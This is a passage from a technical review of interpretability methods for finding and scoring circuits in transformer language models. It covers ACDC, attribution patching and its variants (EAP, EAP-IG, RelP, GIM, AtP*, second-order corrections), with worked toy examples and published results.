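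Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied the test to induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If "Nathan" appeared earlier in a text, these heads help the model complete a later "N" with "athan". Elhage and colleagues had described a minimal mechanism in which a head in one layer marks each token with the token before it, and an induction head in a later layer looks for that mark. The test used a transformer with two attention layers, eight heads per layer and no MLPs, on 100,000 text samples. The metric was the change in the model's loss (its prediction error) on each token, and the baseline corrupted all paths through the two induction heads.

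The minimal mechanism explained only 28.2% of their effect. Each refinement added paths:

| Hypothesis | Share explained |
|---|---|
| Minimal mechanism | 28.2% |
| Also include first-layer heads that read the relevant token itself | 48.6% |
| Also match on up to three recent tokens | 55.2% |
| Also let one head copy tokens that tend to recur | 73.5% |

The last refinement came from inspecting the tokens on which the third hypothesis failed. One of the two heads also appeared to repeat certain earlier tokens whether or not the sequence matched. Even with this refinement, about a quarter of the effect remained unexplained, though the model was far simpler than GPT-2 small.

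A high score means that the listed paths are sufficient for the behaviour, but the list may still be incomplete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of an output decided by a majority vote among identical units, where any majority fully explains the output even though the other units also contribute. They also warn against comparing averages, as the 87% figure for the indirect object circuit does, because the errors cancel if a circuit scores too high on some prompts and too low on others. They avoid this by measuring the change on each input before averaging.

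### Removing connections automatically

Finding these paths by hand takes a lot of work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the full network and goes through the units from the output back to the input. For each connection into a unit, it replaces what the connection carries with the value from the corrupted run. It then measures how far the output has moved from that of the full network, using the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If *G* is the full network and *H* is what remains of it so far, ACDC removes a connection for good when

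KL(*G*, *H* without the connection) − KL(*G*, *H*) < *τ*

Otherwise it keeps the connection. The threshold *τ* is the researcher's choice.

We can run ACDC on the two-unit example by using the distance from *y* = 5 in place of the KL divergence:

| Threshold | Connections kept | *y* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A → B, B → *y*, A → *y* | 5 |
| 2.5 | A → B, B → *y* | 3 |
| 4 | None | 0 |

With a threshold of 4, ACDC removes everything and *y* falls by 5. This can happen because the threshold limits the damage from each removal, not the total damage.

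The same choice has large effects in real models. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on a four-layer model that predicts which variable name comes next in the documentation of a Python function. With a threshold of 0.005, ACDC kept 258 of 1,377 connections, and the average logit difference was 0.58, compared with 0.48 in the full model. With a threshold of 0.095, it kept 34 connections and the logit difference fell to −1.7, which means that on average the circuit gave wrong names higher scores than the correct one. Those 34 connections closely matched a circuit of 37 that earlier researchers had proposed by hand, which had a logit difference of −1.6. A circuit can therefore match a human explanation and still fail at the task.

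On the indirect object task, ACDC with a threshold of 0.0575 found a circuit with nine heads, all of them among the 26 in the circuit published by Wang and colleagues. With the threshold lowered to 0.00398, it kept 443 of 32,923 connections. This larger circuit included the negative name movers, which the smaller one had missed, but also several heads that are not in the published circuit. No threshold makes ACDC recover exactly the published circuit, though that circuit isn't a perfect standard.

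The order of removal matters because ACDC tests each connection in a network from which it has already removed others. Take the OR gate from the previous section, with both inputs at 1. Removing the first input leaves the output at 1, so ACDC discards it. Removing the second input would now change the output, so ACDC keeps it. ACDC therefore discards whichever input it tests first, although the two are identical. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this in a small transformer built to contain an OR gate. On an induction task, they also got better circuits by testing the heads of each layer in ascending rather than descending order.

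The choice of metric also affects the results. Conmy and colleagues measured how well ACDC separated the connections in the published indirect object circuit from all others, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. ACDC scored 0.87 with the KL divergence and 0.59 with the logit difference. Some of the larger runs on GPT-2 small took several hours, so later work often estimates the effects of connections from gradients instead.

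### Pairs of attention heads in deductive reasoning

Two 2026 studies apply these ideas to influence between units. In *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) scored pairs of attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4. The models received facts and rules about letters, with worked examples, and had to derive a conclusion step by step. At each step the model chose which facts to use, when to stop adding facts, and which rule to apply. The corrupted prompts changed a fact, a rule or the search strategy in the examples, so that a different choice became correct.

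They first used activation patching to find the most important heads for each choice. For each pair among these, they corrupted the earlier head in a clean run, recorded the later head's activation, and inserted that activation into a second clean run:

score = average of [*p*(correct token with the later head's recorded activation) − *p*(correct token)]

This resembles the five steps above, but the equations omit step 3, which holds the heads in between fixed. As written, the score therefore covers every route from one head to the other. In the example with C, it would use the change of −3 in B, not the direct change of −2. The score also measures the change in a token's probability, so it would miss any effect on the later head that doesn't reach the output.

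In Llama, two of the strongest connections ran from heads in layers 11 and 12 to a head in layer 19 and seem to carry the conditions of the rules. In general, earlier heads processed the facts and rules, and later heads determined the choices. Nguyen and colleagues then zeroed the heads that were most important for all three choices, about 3% of the heads in each model. The share of correct reasoning steps fell to nearly zero in all four models, from about 65% in Qwen3-8B and 50% in Llama. Removing 3% of heads at random did much less damage. However, removing the selected heads also hurt performance on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, more than random removal did, so the heads are not specific to deduction.

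This is good evidence that the heads matter for the task, but little evidence about the scores for pairs, because removing a head cuts all of its connections. Testing those scores would require cutting single connections and comparing the damage.

### Direct inputs to single neurons

Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, used the receiving neuron's own value as the metric. They studied the neurons in the MLPs (also called feed-forward networks, or FFNs) of four GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and of Qwen2.5-0.5B. Before its nonlinear function, a neuron's value is a sum of direct contributions from earlier units:

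*z* = (sum over earlier units *s* of *c*ₛ × (**w** · **u**ₛ)) / *Z* + *b*

Here *c*ₛ is the activation of unit *s*, **u**ₛ is the direction it writes to the residual stream, **w** is the neuron's input weights, *Z* is the normalisation factor and *b* is a constant. The earlier units are neurons and individual dimensions of the attention output, together with the embeddings. Knittel and Pfister ranked each unit by how much its contribution varies across inputs:

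relevance of *s* = (**w** · **u**ₛ)² × variance of (*c*ₛ / *Z*)

A unit ranks highly if its output is well aligned with the neuron's input weights and its activation varies a lot. The calculation uses only the weights and some statistics from sample text, so it requires no training or intervention.

To test the ranking, they kept the actual contributions of the top units, set all others to their averages, and recalculated *z*. They then scored how well the new value distinguished cases in which the neuron was clearly active from those in which it wasn't, again from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect). With only 5% of the inputs kept, the score was above 0.9 in most layers. Randomly chosen inputs did much worse, scoring only about 0.7 to 0.86 in the middle layer of each model even when 25% were kept. In several GPT-2 models, ranking by the weights alone worked almost as well as the full method.

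However, 5% of the inputs is still about 2,100 units for a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 small. Many of these units are inactive on any one text, and the results barely changed when Knittel and Pfister counted only the most active 5% of neurons in each earlier layer.

This test changes only the contributions that enter one neuron directly. All the earlier units keep the values they had in the normal run, so the intervention does not propagate through the network. A unit outside the top 5% could still strongly influence the neuron by changing units in the top 5%. In the example with C, the test could measure A's direct contribution to B but not the influence that reaches B through C.

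Knittel and Pfister therefore ran a second test in which they restricted the inputs of all MLP neurons in every layer at once, so that errors carried forward. Perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text, stayed close to normal when they kept a moderate share of the inputs but rose as they kept fewer. Their method's advantage over keeping the most variable units for every neuron began to shrink when they kept between 10% and 5% of the inputs in the two smaller GPT-2 models, around 15% in the two larger ones, and between 25% and 15% in Qwen. Keeping 5% of the inputs, which was enough to reproduce single neurons in isolation, was therefore not enough for the whole networks.

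## Estimating many influences from one backward pass

Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the results of activation patching for every unit at once. Activation patching needs a forward pass for each measurement, which becomes impractical for individual neurons or for every connection in a large model. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* replaces these passes with a linear approximation.

### Attribution patching

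Keep the input fixed and treat the metric *M* as a function of one unit's activation, with everything after the unit recomputing as usual. If the activation is *a* on the clean input and *a*′ on the corrupted one, activation patching measures *M*(*a*′) − *M*(*a*). A Taylor expansion expresses *M*(*a*′) through derivatives at *a*:

*M*(*a*′) = *M*(*a*) + (*a*′ − *a*) · ∇*M*(*a*) + terms in the square and higher powers of (*a*′ − *a*)

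Attribution patching keeps only the first-order term:

estimated effect = (*a*′ − *a*) · ∇*M*(*a*)

For a neuron, the estimate is the change in its output multiplied by the gradient. An attention head's output is a list of numbers, so the researcher multiplies the change in each number by its gradient and adds the results. The gradient accounts for every route from the unit to the metric, so the formula estimates the total effect.

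The method needs a forward pass on the clean input to get *a*, a forward pass on the corrupted input to get *a*′, and a backward pass from the metric in the clean run. The backward pass gives the gradients for all units in the same unmodified run, so no unit needs a separate run. The estimates then require only subtraction, multiplication and addition. However, a backward pass starts from a single number, so it scores every unit against only one metric.

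Nanda estimated the speedup for GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads. Patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes about as long as four forward passes, counting its backward pass as roughly two. That makes it about 30,000 times faster. Nanda concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because a researcher could first patch each head at all positions together and then patch only the important heads position by position.

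Because the approximation is linear, scores within a layer add up. For example, an attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores. Scores from different layers don't add up, because an earlier unit's score already includes its effects through later units.

### The estimate in the two-unit example

In the worked example (B = ReLU(A − 1) and *y* = 3B + A), moving A from its clean value of 2 to its corrupted value of 0 changes *y* by −5. The gradient at the clean input is 4 (3 through B and 1 directly), so attribution patching estimates the change as −2 × 4 = −8. It overestimates the size of the change because the slope falls from 4 to 1 once A is below 1.

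Attribution patching can also estimate the effect of replacing corrupted activations with clean ones, which is how Nanda mostly uses it. The gradient then comes from the corrupted run, where it is 1. The estimate for restoring A is 2 × 1 = +2, while the true effect is +5. This estimate is 60% too small, whereas the estimate in the opposite direction, for the same pair of inputs, was 60% too large.

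Nanda compared attribution patching with activation patching on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. Attribution patching was accurate for attention heads and most layers, but inaccurate for the first MLP and the whole residual stream. Nanda recommends using it for exploration, then checking the highest-scoring units with activation patching.

### Scoring connections

Nanda also extended the approximation to connections, and Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used it to find circuits. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), scores each connection from a sender to a receiver:

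estimated effect = (sender's corrupted output − sender's clean output) · gradient of the metric at the receiver's input

In a transformer, a receiver's input is the sum of the outputs of earlier units. Raising any one of those outputs by 0.01 raises the sum by 0.01, so the gradient through that input is the same for all of them. One gradient per receiver therefore covers every connection into it, and the same three passes score all of GPT-2 small's more than 32,000 connections.

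For the worked example, the scores from the clean run are:

| Unit or connection | Change | Gradient | Estimated effect on *y* | True effect on *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 4 | −8 | −5 |
| B | −1 | 3 | −3 | −3 |
| A → B | −2 | 3 | −6 | −3 |
| A → *y* | −2 | 1 | −2 | −2 |

The scores of A's two connections add up to A's own score of −8. All the error is in the connection to B, which passes through the ReLU.

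EAP estimates a connection's effect on the output, not on the receiver. The score of −6 for A → B estimates the change of −3 in *y*. If nothing after B used its value, the score would be zero, however strongly A affected B. A researcher who wants the effect on B can use B itself as the metric. The gradient of B with respect to A is 1 at the clean input, which gives an estimate of −2 for a true change of −1. However, this requires a separate backward pass for every receiver, which takes a lot of compute in large networks.

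To find a circuit, Syed and colleagues ranked the connections by the absolute size of their scores and kept the highest. They compared the results with previously published circuits for three tasks. EAP recovered these circuits better than ACDC on two of the tasks, even though its scores only loosely matched those from activation patching in the one model where they checked. In that model, they improved the results further by running ACDC on the connections they had kept with EAP.

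### Averaging the gradient along a path

Both estimates for A are wrong because they use the slope at one end of the change. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed an alternative called integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which averages the slope over the whole change. They developed it to measure how much each part of an input contributes to a network's output *F*. For an input *x* and a baseline *x*′, such as a black image, the score of the *i*th number in the input is

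IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × average of ∂*F*/∂*x*ᵢ along the straight line from *x*′ to *x*

In the worked example, the slope is 1 as A moves from 0 to 1, and it is 4 as A moves from 1 to 2. The average slope is 2.5, and multiplying this by the size of the total change in A (2) gives the exact size of the effect (5).

This follows from completeness, meaning that the scores add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′). *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) derives completeness from the fundamental theorem of line integrals, by which adding up the slope along a path gives the total change between its ends. When only one unit changes, its score is the total change, which is also the result of activation patching.

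When several units move together, only the sum of their scores is exact. In the earlier example *y* = A × B, if A moves from 0 to 2 while B moves from 0 to 1, integrated gradients give each a score of 1, which correctly add up to 2. But setting either one alone back to 0 lowers *y* by 2, so each score is half the effect that activation patching would find. How the total is divided also depends on the path. If A moved first, A would get 0 and B would get 2. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that several sets of axioms single out the straight-line version, but each set fixes the path and the class of permitted methods in advance.

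Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined integrated gradients with EAP. Their method, EAP-IG, mixes the clean and corrupted input embeddings in several proportions and computes the gradients for each mixture:

estimated effect = (sender's corrupted output − sender's clean output) · average gradient at the receiver's input over *m* mixtures

With *m* = 1, the only mixture is the clean input, so the method is the same as EAP. Hanna and colleagues use *m* = 5, which takes five forward and five backward passes, plus a forward pass on the corrupted input. If A is the input in the worked example, the five mixtures set it to 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The average slope is 2.8, and the estimated total effect of A is −5.6, much closer to −5 than the original estimate of −8. But completeness doesn't carry over to most connections deeper in the network, because their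 activations need not follow a straight line when the embeddings do.

EAP-IG can also use the KL divergence between the patched and unpatched outputs as its metric. EAP can't, because the divergence is at its minimum of zero in the unpatched run, so every gradient and score is zero. EAP-IG avoids this by taking gradients at the mixed inputs, whose outputs differ from those of the unpatched run.

Hanna and colleagues tested the resulting circuits on six tasks in GPT-2 small by corrupting every connection outside the circuit. With the same task metric, the EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as the EAP circuits. The difference was large for subject–verb agreement, where EAP's circuits failed completely until they contained 1,000 connections. The failing circuits lacked the connection from the embeddings to the first MLP, which is essential for this task. On the indirect object task, both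 methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance when they used the logit difference, while circuits based on activation patching quickly exceeded 80%.

The improvement doesn't seem to come from more accurate estimates overall, since EAP-IG's errors were not consistently smaller than EAP's, and the errors of both methods were much larger than the difference between them. But EAP-IG's scores correlated better with those of activation patching, and it was better at identifying the few dozen most important connections.

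Two other ways of averaging gave similar results. Marks and colleagues (2024) interpolate the activations inside the network instead of the input embeddings, which is slower because each layer needs its own set of passes. A simpler version averages the gradients at only the clean and corrupted inputs, so it needs two forward and two backward passes. EAP-IG outperformed this version on only one of the six tasks. In the worked example, the simpler version gives exactly 2.5, but only because the ReLU switches on halfway between the two values of A.

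### Replacing gradients with relevance rules

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the cost of attribution patching, two forward passes and one backward pass, but replace the gradient with a different coefficient:

estimated effect = (*a*′ − *a*) · *ρ*

The coefficient *ρ* comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that divides a network's output among its units layer by layer. Its rules treat parts of the calculation as constants during the backward pass. For example, many language models use the activation function GELU, which multiplies its input *x* by a factor Φ(*x*) between 0 and 1. The ordinary gradient accounts for changes in both *x* and the factor, whereas RelP keeps the factor constant. At *x* = −1, the gradient is about −0.08, but RelP uses the factor, about 0.16. Multiplying the factor by the change in *x* gives the exact change in GELU's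 output if *x* moves to zero, while the gradient is only accurate for small changes.

RelP also keeps the divisor in each normalisation step constant. In models whose MLPs multiply two signals, it halves the gradient that goes to each signal. Linear layers keep their ordinary gradients. None of this would improve the estimate for A in the worked example, which would still be −8, because the output of an active ReLU divided by its input is 1, the same as its slope.

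Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts for the indirect object task, using eight models. The table gives the correlations for three of them:

| Model | MLPs, attribution patching | MLPs, RelP | Attention, attribution patching | Attention, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 |
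| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 |

The improvement is largest for MLPs. For attention outputs, attribution patching was already accurate in most of the smaller models, and in GPT-2 small RelP did slightly worse. RelP was least accurate in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, so how well it works at larger scales is uncertain. A high correlation also doesn't mean that the estimates are the right size, since doubling them all would leave the correlation unchanged.

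In a second experiment, on subject–verb agreement in the small model Pythia-70M, RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps. RelP's disadvantage is that researchers have to choose suitable rules for each architecture.

### Changing how gradients pass through attention

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) introduced gradient interaction modifications (GIM), which also change only the backward pass. The paper applies GIM within EAP, so the combined method needs the same two forward passes and one backward pass as EAP alone.

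Their new modification concerns the softmax function, which turns an attention head's raw scores for the different positions into weights that sum to 1. Suppose two positions carry the same information and share most of the weight. Lowering the score of one shifts weight to the other, so the head's output hardly changes. The gradient for each score is then close to zero, even though lowering both would have a large effect. For position *j*, the gradient is

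∂*M*/∂(score of *j*) = *s*ⱼ × sum over other positions *k* of *s*ₖ × (*g*ⱼ − *g*ₖ)

Here *s* is a position's weight and *g* is the gradient of the metric with respect to that weight. Two positions with the same content have the same *g*, so their difference is zero and only positions with different content contribute to the sum. If those positions have tiny weights, the resulting gradient is also tiny.

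For the backward pass, GIM recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature, which makes the weights more equal. Suppose the scores are 4, 4 and 0, and *g* is 1 for the first two positions and 0 for the third. The weights are about 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009, and the formula gives 0.0045 for the first score. At a temperature of 2, which Edin and colleagues use, the weights become about 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063. The same formula then gives 0.030, so the first score no longer looks unimportant.

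GIM also freezes the normalisation divisor and halves gradients wherever the network multiplies two signals, including in attention. Edin and colleagues explain the halving with an example. If *X* is 3, the query is 4*X* = 12 and the key is 5*X* = 15, then setting *X* to zero reduces their product from 180 to 0. The gradient is 4 × 15 + 12 × 5 = 120, which gives an estimate of 3 × 120 = 360, twice the true effect. Halving the gradient corrects this. However, if changing *X* affected only the query, the ordinary gradient would already give 180, and halving it would give 90. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the correction is too coarse in such cases.

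On a benchmark for finding circuits, GIM had the highest average on one of the two measures and was about level with EAP-IG on the other. Edin and colleagues also removed GIM's three modifications one at a time and tested each version on the related task of scoring input tokens. Removing the softmax change generally had the smallest effect. For Gemma-2 2B on a set of yes-or-no questions, GIM scored 0.59 on a measure of how much the prediction worsens without the highest-ranked tokens. It scored 0.53 without the softmax change, 0.37 without the frozen divisor, and 0.09 without the halving.

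The softmax change also makes GIM estimate the effect of changing several attention scores together, so it can overstate the effect of changing only one. GIM therefore doesn't aim to reproduce activation patching. Edin and colleagues assume that every change affects all the scores that can compensate for each other, an assumption they say may not hold for some inputs and models.

### Scoring every neuron in larger models

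Attribution patching takes little compute, so it can score individual neurons in much larger models. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) applied it to every MLP neuron in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of similar prompts with different correct answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". A neuron's score was the difference in its activation between the two prompts, multiplied by the gradient of the logit difference between the two answers.

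Han and colleagues then selected the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. On average, these sets overlapped by 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and by 3.0% for tasks in different domains. To check that the neurons influence the models' answers, they replaced each set's activations with those from the alternative prompts and tested the models on the other 45 tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on tasks in the same domain and 2.5% on tasks in other domains. The effect was weakest for social reasoning, where accuracy fell by 7.9% within the domain and 2.0% outside it.

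The comparison between domains is a good control because the sets are the same size and come from the same procedure. It is strong evidence that attribution patching can find groups of neurons that matter for a type of task. But Han and colleagues intervened on each group as a whole, so the accuracy drops can't confirm any single neuron's score. A group could have a large effect even if many of its neurons were unimportant.

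## Where gradient estimates fail and how they are corrected

Attribution patching is inaccurate whenever the slope of the metric changes between a unit's clean and corrupted values. Researchers often follow it with activation patching of the highest-scoring units, which reveals any overestimates among them. Underestimates do more harm because researchers never test the units whose estimates are far too low.

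In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) made what they describe as the first systematic study of attribution patching and other fast alternatives to activation patching. They identified two common reasons why attribution patching misses important units: saturated attention, and direct and indirect effects that nearly cancel. Their improved method, AtP\*, corrects for both. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) instead attribute most of the error to curvature in the layers after the unit.

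### Saturated attention

A unit is saturated when it lies on a flat part of a nonlinear function, where small changes have almost no effect. This often happens in attention. Once a position's score is far above the others, its attention weight is close to 1 and small changes to the score barely affect it.

Suppose an attention head divides its attention between two positions. The weight on the first is then the logistic function of its score minus the second's. Suppose this difference is 6 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, and the metric is 10 times the weight.

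| Method | Change in weight | Change in metric |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching (true effect) | 0.998 to 0.5, or −0.498 | −4.98 |
| Attribution patching | −6 × 0.0025 = −0.015 | −0.15 |
| AtP\* | −0.498 | −4.98 |

Attribution patching underestimates the effect by a factor of about 34 because the slope at the clean input is nearly zero. This kind of error also matters when researchers train a network to lower its estimated influences (discussed below).

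For queries and keys, AtP\* recomputes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for the steps after it:

estimated effect = (attention weights after the patch − clean attention weights) · gradient of the metric with respect to the weights

This gives the exact effect in the example because the metric is linear in the weight. In a real network, the later layers still introduce some error.

Correcting all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes. For the queries, combining the corrupted queries with the clean keys gives all the new weights in about the time of one normal attention calculation. Keys are harder because one key affects the attention of every later position, and recomputing the weights separately for each key would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt length. Kramár and colleagues avoid this by using the fact that when one score in a softmax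 changes, the other weights keep the same proportions to each other, so the new weight on one key determines all the rest.

Unlike GIM, AtP\* estimates the effect of changing one query or key at a time, as activation patching does.

### Effects that nearly cancel

Suppose a unit raises the metric by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through a later layer, for a total effect of +1. If attribution patching gets the direct effect right but estimates the indirect effect as −9.9, a 10% error, the estimated total is +0.1, a tenth of the true value.

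To find such units, AtP\* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient that passes through that layer's output. This technique, GradDrop, then averages the sizes of the resulting estimates:

score = (1 / (*L* − 1)) × sum over layers *l* of |estimate with layer *l* blocked|

Here *L* is the number of layers. The divisor is *L* − 1 because blocking the unit's own layer always gives an estimate of zero.

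In a model with 24 layers, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect in the example gives an estimate of 10. Blocking the unit's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other 22 layers leaves the estimate at 0.1. The score is (10 + 22 × 0.1) / 23, or about 0.53. This is about half the true effect but five times the original estimate, so the unit is more likely to reach the second step. A unit whose effects cancel completely would also get a high score, and activation patching would then show that its total effect is zero.

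Evidence that cancellation causes the errors in practice is limited. Kramár and colleagues looked at three neurons in Pythia-12B that attribution patching had ranked much too low and GradDrop had recovered. In two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, compared with a median of 0.77 among units with any direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

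### Tests on the Pythia models

Kramár and colleagues tested these methods on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The units were the queries, keys, values and outputs of attention heads in some experiments and MLP neurons in others. The same component counted as a separate unit at each token position.

The experiments used three single pairs of prompts and two larger sets. One pair matched Barcelona and Spain with Beijing and China, another used an indirect object sentence, and the third consisted of two unrelated texts. One of the larger sets had 120 indirect object pairs, and the other had prompts that continue with "a" or "an". The metric was the negative log-probability of the correct next token.

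For each method, they counted the forward passes needed to find and confirm the units with the largest true effects, including the cost of computing the estimates. They compared attribution patching with several ways of searching without gradients:

- patching units one at a time in random order
- patching fixed groups of units and then searching the groups with the largest effects
- patching random subsets and inferring each unit's effect from the results

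Attribution patching was more efficient than all of these methods, and AtP\* missed fewer important units than attribution patching did. For attention units on the Barcelona prompts in Pythia-12B, most of the improvement came from recomputing the softmax. GradDrop needs one backward pass per layer, or about half as many if the researcher reuses intermediate results, so it is only worthwhile when it finds units that the version without it misses.

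Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective on the unrelated texts, so it doesn't seem to depend on carefully matched prompts. GradDrop helped less when results were averaged over many prompt pairs, because cancellation tends to be specific to one pair. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the full AtP\* for a single pair, but only the softmax correction for attention units and ordinary attribution patching for neurons for a larger set.

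These experiments test whether the methods rank units correctly, but not how close the estimates are to the true effects, which a researcher needs to know to measure the strength of an influence. They also cover only one family of models.

### Bounding the effects of missed units

AtP\* can still miss important units, so Kramár and colleagues developed a test for how large a missed effect could be. The researcher picks a random subset of units, including each with probability *p*, and patches the whole subset at once. After many repetitions, the estimate for a unit is

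estimated effect = average effect of subsets that include the unit − average effect of subsets that don't

Every run provides information about all units. The estimates are noisy because the rest of the subset changes each time, but the spread of the results gives a statistical upper bound on each unit's effect. The highest bound among the units that AtP\* ranked low is then the largest effect the researcher could have missed, at a chosen level of confidence.

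Kramár and colleagues ran this test on the units outside AtP\*'s top 1,024. In one case, with a single prompt pair, the test detected the largest missed unit fairly early. In another, with many prompt pairs, there was no large missed unit, and the bound kept falling as they took more samples. The test takes relatively little compute for a large set of prompts because each run can use a different pair.

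However, the test assumes that the effects of different units roughly add up. In the earlier OR gate, with both inputs at 1, patching A alone has no effect, but patching A and B together lowers the output by 1. If *p* is 0.1, one in ten of the subsets that include A also includes B, so the estimated effect of A is −0.1 instead of 0. When units interact only in pairs, this bias equals *p* times the sum of the unit's interactions with all other units.

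### Curvature and the second-order correction

Zhang and Wang add the second-order term of the Taylor expansion to the attribution patching estimate. Let *δ* be the change in the unit's activation and *H* the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to that activation. Then

error of attribution patching = ½ *δ*ᵀ*Hδ* + remainder

corrected estimate = gradient · *δ* + ½ *δ*ᵀ*Hδ*

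Suppose the metric is *M*(*a*) = *a*² and the activation moves from 1 to 2, so *δ* is 1. The true change is 3. The gradient at 1 is 2, so the first-order estimate is 2. The second derivative is also 2, so the correction adds ½ × 2 × 1² = 1 and gives the exact answer. For *a*³, the true change is 7, the first-order estimate is 3 and the corrected estimate is 6. The corrected estimate is still 1 too low because the third derivative is not zero.

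Calculating the full Hessian of a large unit would take a lot of compute, but the correction requires only the product *Hδ*. A second backward pass, through the gradient calculation, gives this Hessian-vector product directly.

The correction can't fix errors caused by ReLU, whose second derivative is zero everywhere except at the bend, where it is undefined. In the two-unit example, where B = ReLU(A − 1), the corrected estimate for A is still −8, while the true effect is −5. Most of the models Zhang and Wang tested use smooth functions such as GELU instead. Softmax and normalisation layers also add curvature, whichever activation function the MLPs use.

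### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang argue that the error comes mainly from later layers, not from a neuron's own activation function. They found that the metric's second derivative was 2 to 66 times as large as the activation function's, and that the two were almost uncorrelated (correlation 0.04). Correcting with the activation function's curvature alone gave errors above 750%.

This comparison is weaker than it looks. The local correction is ½ *f*″(*z*)*δ*², where *f* is the activation function and *z* its input. As written, the formula omits the gradient of the metric with respect to the neuron's output, so it measures a change in the neuron rather than in the metric, and a large error is unsurprising.

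For neurons, the error of gradient estimates seems to depend heavily on whether the patch is applied before or after the activation function. In Pythia-410M, patching before the function gave a median error of 35.2%, while patching after it gave 4.3%. Kramár and colleagues note that the true effect should be the same in both cases, so they patch after the function. The Hessian-vector correction reduced the error before the function to 11.7%, which is still higher than the uncorrected error after it. Choosing where to take the gradient therefore seems to help more for neurons than the correction does.

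Zhang and Wang's explanation fits attention heads better. They patched each head's output, which has no activation function of its own, so any curvature must come from later computation in the network.

### Correcting in several steps

The second-order correction can make an estimate worse if the change in activation is large. Suppose the metric is 1 − *e*⁻ᵃ and the activation moves from 0 to 4. The true change is 0.98, and the first-order estimate is 4. The second-order term is −8, so the corrected estimate is −4, which has the wrong sign and a larger error than the first-order estimate.

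Zhang and Wang therefore also split the change into *K* equal steps and recompute the gradient and the correction at each step. In this example, five steps give 0.86. They prove that

size of the remaining error ≤ *L*₃ × |*δ*|³ / (6*K*²)

where *L*₃ limits how quickly the second derivatives can change along the path. Doubling the number of steps doubles the cost and reduces this limit to a quarter.

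In the ReLU example, the second-order terms are all zero, so the multi-step method simply averages the gradients along the path. With five steps, it gives −5.6 for A, the same as the average over five mixtures in the previous section.

### Results of the correction

Zhang and Wang evaluated the correction on models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For each prompt, they calculated the average error in the estimates for the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The table gives some of the results.

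| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, factual recall | 41.57% | 35.79% | 32.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |
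| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% |

The correction worked well on the indirect object task in most models. One head in layer 4 of GPT-2 small had the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching underestimated it by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. The one-step correction moved it up to 12th. In Pythia-410M, however, the one-step correction more than doubled attribution patching's error, and even five steps reduced that error only slightly.

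In the five models tested on factual recall, the five-step correction left between 77% and 94% of the original error. The results look much better for a typical head than for the most important ones. On the factual prompts in Pythia-410M, the one-step correction reduced the median error across all heads from 4.1% to 1.1%, but the error for the top five heads fell only from 68.65% to 65.58%.

The remaining errors may not come from the Taylor approximation. Zhang and Wang also applied integrated gradients to one head at a time, which should approach the exact effect as the number of steps increases. On factual recall in Gemma-2-2B, ten steps left an error of 40.57%, almost the same as the five-step correction's 40.66%. On the indirect object task in Pythia-410M, the error rose from 17.26% with ten steps to 18.47% with 35. The estimates and the reference measurements may not describe exactly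 the same intervention, but the published results aren't enough to tell.

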